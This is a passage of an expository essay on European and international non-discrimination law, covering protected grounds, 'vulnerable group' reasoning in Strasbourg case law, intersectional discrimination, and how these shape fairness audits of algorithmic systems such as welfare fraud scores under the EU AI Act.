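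General Comment No. 20 also places descent and caste under birth. Caste systems assign people at birth to ranked groups and often restrict whom they can marry or what work they can do. In India, Dalits, once called "untouchables", were ranked lowest. The UN committee against racial discrimination decided in 2002 that "descent" in its convention covers caste. India disagrees, although its constitution forbids caste discrimination. The Strasbourg Court's *Petrov* judgment dealt with a caste that prisoners had imposed on an adult, so it did not decide whether hereditary caste counts as birth.

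Britain has also struggled to classify caste. Parliament told the government in 2013 to add caste to the Equality Act, but ministers decided in 2018 not to. They relied on *Chandhok v. Tirkey* (2014), in which an employment appeal judge held that existing protection for ethnic origin could cover some caste claims. That solution is reasonable when caste and ethnicity overlap, but less secure when the two people in a dispute share a language, religion and national background and differ only in caste.

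Software can learn about caste without a caste field, since many South Asian surnames suggest it and language models train on text that contains stereotypes about it. In October 2025 the journalist Nilesh Christopher reported a test of OpenAI's GPT-5 in *MIT Technology Review*. The testers asked it to fill in a missing word in 105 sentences with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin", the priestly caste at the top of the hierarchy. Some sentences described a flattering quality and others a degrading job. GPT-5 chose the stereotypical answer 80 times, or 76%. A model choosing at random would have done so about 52 times. The older GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the prompts, while GPT-5 almost never refused.

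The result is strong evidence that the model had learned the stereotypes and would repeat them. It is weaker evidence about hiring decisions, because the test forced a choice between two castes and gave no other information about the person, whereas an employer's program would process a whole CV. A tester could measure discrimination in hiring by submitting identical CVs under surnames associated with different castes and comparing the scores.

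### Grounds the courts have added

The Strasbourg Court has accepted several grounds that Article 14 does not list but that are now familiar from national equality laws. It usually did so in disputes about family life, residence or tax, and sometimes recognised the ground but rejected the complaint.

| Ground | Early case | Complaint | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | *Salgueiro da Silva Mouta v. Portugal* (1999) | Father lost custody partly because he lived with a man | Yes |
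| Disability | *Glor v. Switzerland* (2009) | Man with diabetes had to pay a tax for not doing the military service he wanted to do | Yes |
| Age | *Schwizgebel v. Switzerland* (2010) | Authorities refused to let a single woman of 47 adopt a second child | No |
| Gender identity | *P.V. v. Spain* (2010) | Court restricted a transgender woman's contact with her son | No |
| Health | *Kiyutin v. Russia* (2011) | Russia refused a residence permit to a man with HIV | Yes |

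The two applicants lost for different reasons. In *Schwizgebel*, the Court gave Switzerland considerable latitude because European states had no common rule on the maximum age for adopting. In *P.V.*, it accepted that the Spanish judges had acted because of the mother's temporary emotional instability and not because she was transgender. Comparing outcomes could not have separated those two explanations, since both applied to her at the same time.

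*Kiyutin* and *Glor* are closer to risk scoring. In *Kiyutin*, Russia assumed that a foreigner with a Russian wife and child would endanger public health because he had HIV, without examining whether he posed a danger. The Court objected to this blanket assumption and described people with HIV as a vulnerable group. In *Glor*, Switzerland exempted people with more serious disabilities from the tax, but the applicant's diabetes fell below its threshold. The Court criticised the authorities for not offering him a less demanding form of service. A single "disabled" column would have grouped him with the people the law exempted.

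The Court also protects people who are disadvantaged because of a relative's disability. In *Guberina v. Croatia* (2016), a father sold his third-floor flat and bought a house because his severely disabled son could not use a building without a lift. Croatia refused him tax relief meant for people buying a home to meet their housing needs, because it considered the flat adequate. The Court found discrimination because the tax office had ignored the son's needs. An auditor who sorted taxpayers by their own disability status would have placed the father in the group without a disability.

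## Protected groups and vulnerable groups

A protected ground such as sex covers men as well as women. The term "vulnerable group" is narrower and refers to people who, according to a court or a law, need special protection because of past or present disadvantage. Every Czech citizen has an ethnic origin and can rely on that ground, but only some Czechs, such as the Roma, belong to an ethnic group that the European Court of Human Rights calls vulnerable.

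*Khamtokhu and Aksenchik v. Russia* (2017) involved both ideas. Two men serving life sentences complained that Russian law exempted women from that punishment. Because sex is a protected ground, they could bring the complaint and Russia had to justify the difference. The Grand Chamber rejected their complaint by ten votes to seven, partly because it considered women in prison vulnerable and in need of protection from violence and sexual abuse.

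An auditor who works from a protected ground such as sex compares men with women and reports a gap in either direction. An auditor who works from vulnerable groups must decide beforehand which group needs protection. This requires evidence about the group's history or present situation, which a file of risk scores does not contain.

### Four judgments on vulnerable groups

The Strasbourg Court began using the idea in cases about Roma and Travellers. Heikkilä notes that lawyers often treat *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001) as the landmark. Sally Chapman, a Gypsy in the Court's terminology, had bought land in Hertfordshire and lived there in a caravan without planning permission, and the authorities tried to make her leave. The Court held that planners should give some special consideration to the needs and way of life of Gypsies, because Gypsies were in a vulnerable position as a minority.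 It still ruled against her, by ten votes to seven on her right to a home and family life and unanimously on discrimination. Three years later, in *Connors v. the United Kingdom*, the Court relied on the same passage when it ruled for a Gypsy family whom a council had evicted from its caravan site without having to prove its accusations of nuisance.

The label had a much larger effect in the European Court of Human Rights' 2010 judgment in *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary*. A Hungarian court had placed a man with manic depression under partial guardianship, and the constitution automatically took away his vote. Governments normally have wide latitude over voting rules, and the Court accepted that Hungary could try to limit the vote to people able to make considered decisions. But it described mentally disabled people as a particularly vulnerable group that had suffered considerable discrimination,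 so it required very weighty reasons for the ban, which Hungary did not have. The ban affected 0.75% of the voting-age population, and there was no evidence that the legislature had weighed the competing interests. The Court's main objection was that nobody had assessed whether this man was capable of voting.

Hungary ended the automatic voting ban in 2012, according to the Council of Europe's *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary*. The UN committee on disability rights went further in *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), holding that even an individual assessment of a disabled person's fitness to vote is discriminatory. Both bodies agreed that the group needed protection, but the Strasbourg Court objected to stereotyping, while the UN committee also objected to individual assessments.

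The European Court of Human Rights again gave the state less latitude in *Case of Kiyutin v. Russia* because it considered people with HIV a vulnerable group. Russia had refused a residence permit to a man with HIV. The judgment describes how fear of contagion in the 1980s produced a stigma that outlasted the ignorance behind it, and how people came to associate the infection with irresponsible behaviour. Only six of the Council of Europe's then 47 members required applicants for residence to test negative. Russia itself admitted tourists without a test, although they could transmit the virus in the same ways as residents.

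The *Kiyutin* judgment also lists the vulnerable groups that the Court had recognised before, but it uses the term loosely. It cites *Burghartz v. Switzerland* (1994) as one example of a group treated differently because of sex. In that case, a husband could not put his own surname before the family name, although a wife could. Swiss husbands have no history of social exclusion. The Court seems to have conflated a suspect ground, which protects both sexes, with a vulnerable group, which should mean only one of them.

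The fourth case, *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), concerned the treatment of an asylum seeker, not discrimination. An Afghan interpreter who had fled the Taliban entered the EU through Greece and travelled on to Belgium, which sent him back to Greece under EU asylum rules. Greece detained him for four days and later for a week in an overcrowded centre at Athens airport, and he then lived for months in a park. The European Court of Human Rights found that both the detention and the destitution were degrading treatment under Article 3 of the Convention.

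His vulnerability as an asylum seeker affected both findings. Greece argued that the detention had been short, but the Court took into account what he had been through on his journey and had probably suffered before it. As for his months in the park, the Court repeated that Article 3 does not oblige states to give everyone a home. But EU law already required Greece to house destitute asylum seekers, and Greece had fewer than 1,000 places for tens of thousands of people. The Court held that officials should not have waited for a man in his position to go to the police and ask for help. It therefore relied on his vulnerability to impose a duty to act, which goes well beyond reviewing a rule more strictly.

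Judge András Sajó agreed that the detention was degrading but did not accept that asylum seekers are a vulnerable group. He wrote that vulnerable groups in the Court's earlier cases had suffered prejudice with lasting effects, whereas asylum seekers share no such history and differ greatly from each other. This applicant spoke English and had paid a smuggler $12,000. Sajó also thought it odd that the state might owe asylum seekers more material help than mentally disabled people, whose vulnerability was deeper but did not result from official inaction. Lourdes Peroni, a legal scholar writing on the blog Strasbourg Observers (2011), replied that groups can be vulnerable for different reasons and that the Court need not limit itself to the reason it used first.

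Sajó was right about the earlier cases, and Peroni gave a good reason for departing from them. But "vulnerable" now has two meanings in the case law. People with HIV qualify because of a history of stigma, and asylum seekers because of trauma and their present dependence on the state. A historical list of grounds could point to groups like people with HIV but has little relevance to asylum seekers.

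The Court has since become more cautious. In *Khlaifia and Others v. Italy* (2016), a case about Tunisians held on Lampedusa and then on ships, the Grand Chamber noted that the men were not asylum seekers and did not have the vulnerability inherent in that status. The men had made much the same sea crossing as asylum seekers. In *Asylum Marginalisation Renewed*, Hudson accuses the Court of "vulnerability backsliding" and argues that it has quietly reversed the principle for asylum seekers too.

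### Whether the label helps

The Court decided both *Alajos Kiss* and *M.S.S.* without Article 14, as it often does when it reasons about vulnerability. *The protection of vulnerable groups and individuals* reports 557 judgments up to January 2014 that contained "vulnerable" or a related word. Kim (2021), in *Les vulnérables*, counted about 33 judgments up to January 2021 in which the Court explicitly addressed an applicant's vulnerability under Article 14. The two searches used different criteria, and the larger count must include passing uses of the word, but the gap still suggests that most of the Court's reasoning about vulnerability takes place outside discrimination law.

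Peroni and Alexandra Timmer published an influential defence of the concept in 2013. In *New publications*, Timmer (2014) summarises their view that the concept can bring the Court closer to "a more robust idea of equality". Under a purely formal approach, a planning rule that applies to everyone treats a Gypsy family and a settled family equally. Once judges consider the Gypsy family's position in society, they can see that the rule burdens that family far more. Peroni and Timmer acknowledged that the concept has pitfalls, and proposed that the Court address them by describing the laws, institutions and attitudes that make a group vulnerable instead of treating weakness as part of the group's nature.

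Kim doubts that this is enough. She mainly objects that the label stigmatises the people it should help and encourages judges to patronise them. Her best example is *D.H.*, the Czech schools case, where the Court doubted that Roma parents, whom it called "often poorly educated", could weigh up the consequences of consenting to a special school. She points out that the applicants had not asked for special protection, only for an end to unjustified discrimination. She thinks the Court should ask how the treatment damaged each person's autonomy.

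Kim's objection that the label "vulnerable" is patronising is convincing for *D.H.* but much less so for *Alajos Kiss*, where the Court used the label to restore a man's chance to vote. In *M.S.S.* the applicant did ask for something special, namely shelter. Much seems to depend on whether the label is used to remove a restriction or to transfer a decision to somebody else. A benefits office that stopped deducting points for guardianship would be removing a restriction. If it sent every disabled claimant to a social worker "for their own protection", Kim's objection would apply in full.

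Kim also shows that the Court applies the label inconsistently. In *Kiyutin*, it named people who suffer because of their sexual orientation as a vulnerable group, but in *Zhdanov and Others v. Russia* (2019), about organisations promoting gay rights, it required strong reasons from Russia without mentioning vulnerability. In *Burlya and Others v. Ukraine* (2018), it called Roma victims of a mob attack vulnerable but did not narrow the state's latitude on that basis. Because the label and the strict standard do not always appear together, the label may matter less than its defenders believe.

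Kim's reading of *J.D. and A*, the British housing benefit case, is less persuasive. One applicant had entered a state protection scheme after severe domestic violence and used her attic as a panic room. The authorities counted it as a spare bedroom and cut her benefit by 14%. She won, and Kim treats her vulnerability as decisive. But the other applicant, who cared for a severely disabled daughter in an adapted home, lost. The difference was that the cut put pressure on the first woman to leave a home that another government scheme was paying to make safe.

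The Roma have been labelled a vulnerable group the longest, so their cases are the best test of what the label achieves. O'Nions concludes that the European Court of Human Rights still takes a narrow, individualistic view of discrimination despite using the label. The Court may criticise a state for failing to investigate a racist motive, but applicants find it very hard to prove that the ill-treatment itself was discriminatory.

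The American legal theorist Martha Fineman, by contrast, objects to dividing people into the vulnerable and the rest, because everyone has a body that can fall ill and everyone depends on others at some stage. The blog Rethinking Disability explains that she regards vulnerability as both universal and particular, since some people face higher risks than others. Her view shifts attention from the group to the institution. In the imaginary benefits office, this would mean asking how much each of the 10,000 recipients depends on the office and what happens to them when a payment stops.

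The usual reply is that a court, like an auditor, has limited time and must choose between claims. Timmer sees the ability to prioritise claims as the main strength of vulnerability reasoning, but an approach that treats everybody as vulnerable gives no order of priority. Kim similarly warns that special protection stops being special as the category grows. Pariotti (2023), in *Vulnerability and Human Rights*, defends the idea more narrowly, by treating human rights as protection against serious threats to basic needs. That would at least provide a ranking, because losing a month's food money is worse than having to send in a form, whoever the recipient is. Fineman's approach is more useful for deciding which systems to audit than for dividing recipients into groups.

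### The argument from the lists

Mayrhofer (2025), in *The concept of vulnerability and its relation to the concepts of inequality*, reviews the ways in which scholars connect vulnerability with discrimination. Some see discrimination as a cause of vulnerability, and others use vulnerability to decide whom to help first. Taking the groups for an audit from discrimination law combines the two. The argument runs as follows:

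1. The lists of grounds record which groups societies have excluded in the past.
2. Systems trained on past decisions repeat that exclusion.
3. The lists therefore show an auditor where to look.

The lists of protected grounds record much real exclusion, but they are better evidence of which exclusions governments were willing to condemn at the time than of which ones existed. The European list follows the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted three years after the end of the Holocaust, and that history helps explain the prominence of race, religion and national minorities. But in 1950 many European states still punished sex between men, and some sterilised disabled people against their will. The drafters listed neither sexual orientation nor disability. They did list property, a ground on which rich landowners have relied.

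Solid examples support the claim about software. Besides the British medical school's program, which copied its selectors' habits, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a 2013 finding that people who searched Google for names common among African Americans saw more adverts suggesting that the person named had an arrest record than people who searched for names common among white Americans. Google presumably had not programmed this, and its software had probably learned which adverts users clicked.

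A system may repeat past exclusion, depending on which records it learns from. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 benefit recipients, 5% of whom commit fraud. Officials distrust group A, so in the past they checked a random 20% of it but only 5% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Recipients who commit fraud | 500 | 500 |
| Recipients whom officials checked | 2,000 | 500 |
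| Fraud cases found | 100 | 25 |
| **Fraud found, as a share of all recipients** | 1% | 0.25% |
| **Fraud found, as a share of recipients checked** | 5% | 5% |

A model trained on everyone's files, with unchecked people counted as honest, will reproduce the officials' prejudice and rate group A as four times as risky. Its scores will send inspectors back to group A, and what they find there will seem to confirm the scores. A model trained only on the checked files will find no difference between the groups, even though the officials are just as prejudiced.

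Even if both premises were entirely true, they would show only that the listed groups are at risk, not that other groups are safe or how much harm any particular member of a listed group faces. Four kinds of people illustrate these limits.

Neither list names asylum seekers, although the Strasbourg Court accepted immigration status as an "other status" in *Bah*. If Sajó is right, they also lack a common history of exclusion, because the group changes with every war. A model would also have little to copy, because someone who arrived last year hardly appears in its training data. Harm is more likely to come from missing data, such as a previous address or a credit history, or from a name that two offices have transliterated differently. An auditor who used the listed ground of national origin to compare foreigners with citizens would average asylum seekers with foreign engineers and students.

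For poor single parents, the premise about software is stronger than the premise about the lists. Xenidis, citing Vincent Dubois, writes that the risk factors in welfare systems reflect stereotypes about poor people that are deeply embedded in the services' practices and forms. In 2023, Belgium stopped using a system called OASIS after researchers exposed a risk of discrimination on grounds of poverty. Whether single parents have a history of exclusion is open to dispute. In the benefit-cap case, the Strasbourg Court saw no evidence that lone parents of very young children had suffered exclusion, but the case of Paula Marckx, an unmarried mother, and her daughter may suggest otherwise. Comparing women with men would detect only part of the harm, because the comparison would include all the women who are neither poor nor single parents.

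No list of protected grounds mentions people with low digital skills, and they could not have had a history of exclusion as a group before services went online. In 2023, 44% of EU residents aged 16 to 74 lacked basic digital skills, according to Eurostat. Past decisions may contain no bias against them, because a clerk could correct a wrongly completed form at the counter. When a website replaces the counter, the same mistake becomes a mismatch in the data and may be treated as a sign of fraud. Comparing age groups would help only partly, because many older people use computers well and some young people do not.

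The argument applies to a wealthy Roma surgeon when a police officer stops her car or a lender's software reacts to her surname, because her wealth does not protect her from that kind of prejudice. It does not apply to a welfare score, which does not affect her because she receives no benefits. Someone who equated vulnerability with need would leave her out and miss the discrimination she does face. The legal ground describes her position better than the idea of vulnerability does.

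The argument therefore justifies including the listed groups in an audit, above all when the software was trained on officials' past decisions, but it gives no reason to exclude other groups. Asylum seekers and people with low digital skills face harm that has little to do with either premise, and an auditor would find it by studying how the office works.

### What AI law requires

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, both adopted in 2024, use protected grounds in some provisions and vulnerability in others, and sometimes leave the choice of groups to whoever carries out the assessment. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, also leaves that choice to the assessor.

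| Provision | Whom it covers | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable because of age, disability or a social or economic situation | Vulnerability |
| AI Act, Article 9(9) | People under 18 and "other vulnerable groups" | Vulnerability, partly left to the developer |
| AI Act, Article 10(2)(f) | Victims of discrimination that EU law prohibits, among others | Mainly grounds |
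| AI Act, Article 27 | Groups likely to be affected in the specific context | Left to the assessor |
| AI convention, Article 10 | People whom existing equality law protects | Grounds, plus a duty to overcome inequalities |
| AI convention, Article 17 | Everyone, without discrimination "on any ground" | Grounds, with no list |
| HUDERIA | People whom the assessment identifies | Left to the assessor |

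Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of people in a vulnerable social or economic situation. Poverty therefore counts as a vulnerability under the ban, although the EU equality directives do not cover it. Because the ban concerns manipulation, it could apply to an app that pressed people in debt to take out ruinous loans. It is unlikely to apply to a benefits office's fraud score, which is not designed to change anyone's behaviour.

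Articles 9, 10 and 27 of the Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. Under Article 9(9), a developer must consider whether such a system is likely to harm children and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups, which the Act does not define. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for risk management, and Xenidis explains that following them will create a presumption that a system complies with the Act. The presumption does not extend to discrimination law. A developer could follow the standards and still build a system that discriminates against women by overlooking single parents.

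Article 10(2)(f) comes closest to the traditional lists of protected grounds. It requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. This second requirement is broad enough to cover harm to people outside the listed groups, but it is far less specific about which groups to compare.

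Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use certain credit and insurance scores to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which categories of people it is likely to affect in that context, what harm those people risk, how humans will supervise it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

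Article 27 is the provision best suited to finding people with low digital skills, since an office knows who struggles with its forms. But it is easy to satisfy badly because it sets no minimum list of groups. An office could write "families receiving childcare benefit" and never ask which families. The preamble says that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, but does not oblige them to. Outsiders can do some checking, because the office must register a summary in an EU database, and equality bodies can demand the underlying documents under Article 77 if they need them for their work. However, only the Commission and national authorities can read the database's section on policing, migration and asylum. Asylum seekers, whom the Court called particularly vulnerable in *M.S.S.*, will therefore have the least public information about the systems that affect them.

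The convention relies more on existing law. Its preamble expresses concern about individuals in vulnerable situations, but Article 10 requires states to respect equality and the ban on discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". A claimant's position will therefore vary with national law, as it already does for poverty. Article 10 also requires measures to overcome inequalities, including structural and historical ones, according to the convention's explanatory report. Article 17 forbids discrimination only in how states carry out the convention, so a state could not reserve its complaints procedure for citizens. Only Article 18 singles out particular groups, requiring states to take account of the needs and vulnerabilities of disabled people and children.

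HUDERIA is the most helpful for finding affected people. The assessment team first establishes what the system will do, where and to whom, and should also ask whether the task needs such a system at all. It then identifies the people with a stake in the system, considers whom its members' backgrounds might lead them to overlook, and consults those it has found. Next it estimates the scale, severity, reversibility and probability of each harm and plans how to reduce it. The team repeats the process as the system or its surroundings change.

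Whether a harm can be reversed would matter a great deal to the families in the Dutch childcare scandal, and no list of protected grounds measures this. A month without money may inconvenience one household and lead to eviction for another. But HUDERIA is optional even for states that join the convention, and it depends on the team's willingness to consult people who may be hard to reach. Asylum seekers and people who do not use the internet, for example, are unlikely to answer an online consultation.

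Much of this law is not yet fully binding. The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. The rules for most high-risk systems, including Articles 9, 10 and 27, were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare and credit. Anyone relying on those articles needs to check the amended dates. Under the original timetable, systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use by August 2026 have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and Xenidis reported in December 2025 that it was not yet in force. Until these rules apply, a person flagged by an existing fraud score still depends mainly on data protection law and the older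 law of protected grounds.

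## From a legal ground to a group in a fairness test

The treaties cover religion in a single word. A fairness test needs a value for each person's religion, and somebody has to decide what the possible values are, where they come from and which ones to compare. *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) argues that a demand for fair algorithms means almost nothing until society has settled such questions, few of which are technical. Most of the researchers work at an Italian bank, where developers have to answer these questions before they can run a fairness test.

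### The decisions inside an audit

An auditor testing the imaginary benefits office with 10,000 recipients first chooses the grounds, based on whichever law comes to mind. The EU's race equality directive covers social protection, but its directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work. An auditor who followed these directives would test for discrimination by ethnic origin but could ignore religion, although Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers both.

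Whoever designs the application form has often already chosen which groups a fairness test can cover. Regoli and colleagues imagine a team that builds a tool for ranking job applicants and removes any bias by sex and nationality. Their manager then points out that the team does not know whether the tool disadvantages people of a particular religion or political opinion, because the form had no questions about either.

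An auditor must then divide the ground into categories. Even for age, this means choosing bands, and the choice can hide differences within a band. Suppose the office investigates 15% of its 200 recipients aged 20 to 24 and 5% of its 800 recipients aged 25 to 29. The rate for everyone in their twenties is 7%. If the rate for people over 60 is also 7%, comparing these two bands shows no difference, despite the 15% rate among recipients aged 20 to 24.

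The auditor then has to find out who belongs to which category. The office may already hold this information, or the auditor can ask recipients, link their files to another register, or estimate each person's category from names and addresses. Each method misses different people. A survey, for example, misses recipients who distrust the office too much to answer, and they may be the people the office treats worst.

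The choice of comparison group can change how large a gap looks. Suppose the office investigates 4% of 5,000 recipients with no migration background, 8% of 4,000 recipients of Turkish origin and 8% of 1,000 recipients of Surinamese origin. Surinamese recipients are twice as likely to be investigated as those with no migration background. But they are only 1.4 times as likely to be investigated as all other recipients, because that group includes the recipients of Turkish origin, who are also investigated at a rate of 8%.

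The auditor then picks a measure, such as the selection rate, which counts everyone in a group, or the false positive rate, which counts only the people who should not have been flagged. Finally, the auditor decides how large a gap must be before chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and what to do about groups too small for a conclusive result. Auditors seldom publish how they made these choices, but fairness researchers publish their experiments, so readers can check what the researchers chose.

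### What fairness researchers test

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 142 papers from 2014 to June 2021, which used 36 tabular datasets in 280 experiments. It compared the columns in these datasets with eight lists of protected grounds. Six came from human rights instruments, including the African Charter, the Arab Charter and the ASEAN declaration, and the other two came from American lending law and EU hiring law.

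All eight lists include religion, but none of the 36 datasets recorded it, or any other belief or opinion. Five of the lists include disability, and three datasets had information about disability or health, but no paper used it as a protected attribute. Columns about wealth and social background were more common, but researchers usually ignored them or used them for another purpose. For example, in the most popular dataset, Adult, which comes from American census records, models predict a person's income.

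Privacy law explains only some of these gaps, by making data on religion and health hard to collect. EU law treats ethnic origin and religion as equally sensitive, but researchers routinely test for racial bias because American authorities record race and publish the data. Wealth has no special protection in privacy law, yet researchers still neglect it. Simson and colleagues suggest that many people see poverty as deserved and so are less inclined to look for bias against the poor.

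One might hope that tests for racial bias would also catch religious bias, because the two often overlap. The researchers are sceptical. American statistics have traditionally counted people from the Middle East and North Africa as white, so a comparison of black and white Americans would put many Muslims in the favoured group. (The US government adopted a separate category for them in 2024, but the popular datasets are older.)

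Even when a dataset records a ground, researchers often discard the smaller groups. The COMPAS dataset on Florida defendants has six racial categories. Of the 69 papers that used it, 59 gave enough information to show how they had treated race:

| What the paper did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Deleted the defendants in some racial groups | 38 |
| Merged several racial groups into one | 20 |
| Kept all six groups | 1 |

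Of the 59 papers, 53 kept only two groups. Only the one paper that used the full data kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

Small sample sizes partly excuse the deletion of these groups. The usual version of the file covers 7,214 defendants, of whom 32 are Asian and 18 Native American, and no statistical method can reveal much about 18 people. But the file also contains 637 Hispanic defendants, enough to detect a large gap. A more likely reason for leaving these groups out is that many methods for correcting bias are simpler to write down and compare when there are only two groups.

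Such choices can determine which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues took a dataset on telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank, in which the task is to predict which customers will open a savings deposit. Nine papers had prepared the data in seven ways. They differed in whether they used age, marital status or occupation as the protected attribute, and in how they divided age into groups. The researchers trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by accuracy and, separately, by how evenly they recognised future savers in each group. The accuracy rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. The average for the fairness rankings was 0.04, so a model's fairness rank in one version barely predicted its rank in another. In one comparison, the second-fairest model in one version was the second-least fair in the other.

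Some errors are more basic. Ten of the 22 papers that used a well-known German credit dataset reported taking each borrower's sex from a column that does not contain enough information to determine it.

A smaller check of papers from two 2023 conferences found little change. Researchers had started using a newer collection of American census data and had run isolated experiments on disability, property and sexual orientation, but still none on religion.

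Tests of language models cover more grounds. The best known, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, has nine categories, including religion, disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi with an app and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. Anthropic was still reporting scores on this test for its new models in 2025.

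BBQ can easily include religion because the people in its questions are imaginary. The tester can write "Muslim" or "Catholic" into a question without using anyone's personal data. But BBQ has no category for language, political opinion or caste, and a separate test found GPT-5 repeating caste stereotypes in 2025. A good BBQ score is also weak evidence that a model's real decisions are fair. A model that declines to guess whether an older or younger person was bad with phones might still rank an older applicant's CV lower.

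### Combinations of grounds in law

Testing one ground at a time can miss people who are worse off because of two grounds together. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this problem in 1989, when she described how courts had rejected claims by black women whose employers treated black men and white women acceptably. Lawyers now call it intersectional discrimination, and courts applying European and international law have dealt with it differently.

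In *B.S. v. Spain* (2012), a Nigerian woman who worked as a prostitute in Palma de Mallorca alleged that police officers had hit her and shouted racist and sexist abuse at her, but had left alone European-looking women doing the same work. The European Court of Human Rights could not establish whether the officers had hit her. But it found that Spain had not investigated properly, and that the Spanish courts had discriminated by ignoring her particular vulnerability as an African woman working as a prostitute. The Court did not use the word "intersectional", although organisations intervening in the case had asked it to recognise the idea.

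In *Yaker v. France*, the UN Human Rights Committee called a woman's conviction under the French ban on full-face veils intersectional discrimination based on gender and religion. Comparing women with men would have shown little, since the ban did not affect most women, and comparing Muslims with other people would have included all the Muslim men, whom it did not affect either.

The EU Court of Justice took the opposite approach in *Parris* (2016). David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension if Parris died first. The pension scheme paid one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris turned 60 in 2006, and Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, so he could never have met the condition. The rule excluded only older gay employees in this way, because heterosexual colleagues of his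 age could have married in time and younger gay colleagues could still register a partnership.

The Court's Advocate General, who gives it an independent opinion before it rules, thought that this was discrimination based on the combination of age and sexual orientation. But the judges found no discrimination on either ground separately and held that EU law recognised no new category for the two together. This reasoning is hard to defend, because the disadvantage existed only in the combination. A 2023 EU directive expressly covers discrimination based on sex combined with another ground, but it applies only to pay.

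If an auditor finds a gap that appears only for older gay men, for example, the Strasbourg Court or the UN Human Rights Committee may therefore take it seriously, but it might not support a claim under EU law. The Strasbourg Court widened this difference by accepting a combined status in *D.A. and R.A.*, the benefit-cap case.

### Combinations of grounds in the data

The statistics can hide a combination just as completely. Suppose the benefits office has 2,500 recipients in each of four groups and investigates them at these rates:

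| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Born in the country | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| **Everyone** | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Women born abroad are three times as likely to face an investigation as women born in the country, even though separate tests by sex and by birthplace find no gap. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

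The obvious remedy, testing every combination of attributes, is difficult because the number of combinations grows exponentially while the number of people in each one shrinks, as Regoli and colleagues point out. Seven yes-or-no attributes give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Among 10,000 recipients, that is an average of 78 people each, but combinations of minorities can be much smaller. Suppose one attribute is sex and each of the other six describes an independent minority of 10%. About 33 women would belong to two particular minorities and none of the other four, and only about four would belong to three particular minorities and none of the other three.

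How many people a test needs depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the office selects 10% of one group and 5% of another. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people each group must contain is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

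The first bracket reflects the chosen error risk and power, the second reflects how much the two rates vary by chance, and the last is the gap between the rates. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a small one takes far more people. Telling a rate of 6% from one of 5% would take about 8,100 people in each group.

A minority that makes up 0.5% of the 10,000 recipients has 50 members. At a selection rate of 10%, about five of them would face an investigation, compared with two or three at 5%. The auditor would need to see at least seven before ruling out chance, and a group with a true rate of 10% reaches seven less than a quarter of the time. Comparing the minority with all other recipients makes a difference easier to detect, but the minority would still need around 200 members for the test to detect it reliably. An office of this size could therefore investigate a small religious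 community at twice the normal rate, and a standard test would usually find no significant difference.

Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. If the office treated everyone alike, 128 separate tests at the 5% level would still produce about six on average. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but then detecting the same gap takes about 1,060 people in each group instead of 430.

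Kearns and colleagues proposed a method for checking fairness across a very large number of subgroups. One algorithm trains a model, and a second searches for the subgroup that the model treats most unequally. The first then adjusts the model to reduce that gap, and the two repeat these steps until the second can no longer find a serious violation. To avoid reacting to chance results in tiny groups, the method multiplies each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population and requires the product to stay below a limit.

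That weighting makes the method practical, but it makes the guarantee very weak for small minorities. With a limit of 0.005, the selection rate for a group containing half the recipients may differ from the average by at most one percentage point. For a group containing 0.5% of recipients, the permitted difference is 100 points, so the office could investigate every member of the group and still pass the test.

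Statisticians can also estimate a small group's rate partly from larger groups that share its characteristics. For example, they can use data on all women and all people born abroad to help estimate the rate for women born abroad. This makes the estimate more stable, but it assumes that women born abroad mostly resemble the two larger groups, when the reason for testing them separately was that they might differ.

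For a small group, an auditor may learn more from testing the software than from the statistics. If the program uses the protected attribute, the auditor can change that one field in a person's file and see whether the score changes, which requires no minimum number of people. This test would have exposed the citizenship field in the Dutch childcare model. It finds nothing if the program never uses the attribute but reacts to something correlated with it. In that case the auditor can at least publish the uncertainty in the statistics. If the office had investigated five of the 50, the auditor could report that its underlying rate for this group is probably between 3% and 22%, a range too wide to show equal treatment.

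### Permission to use sensitive data

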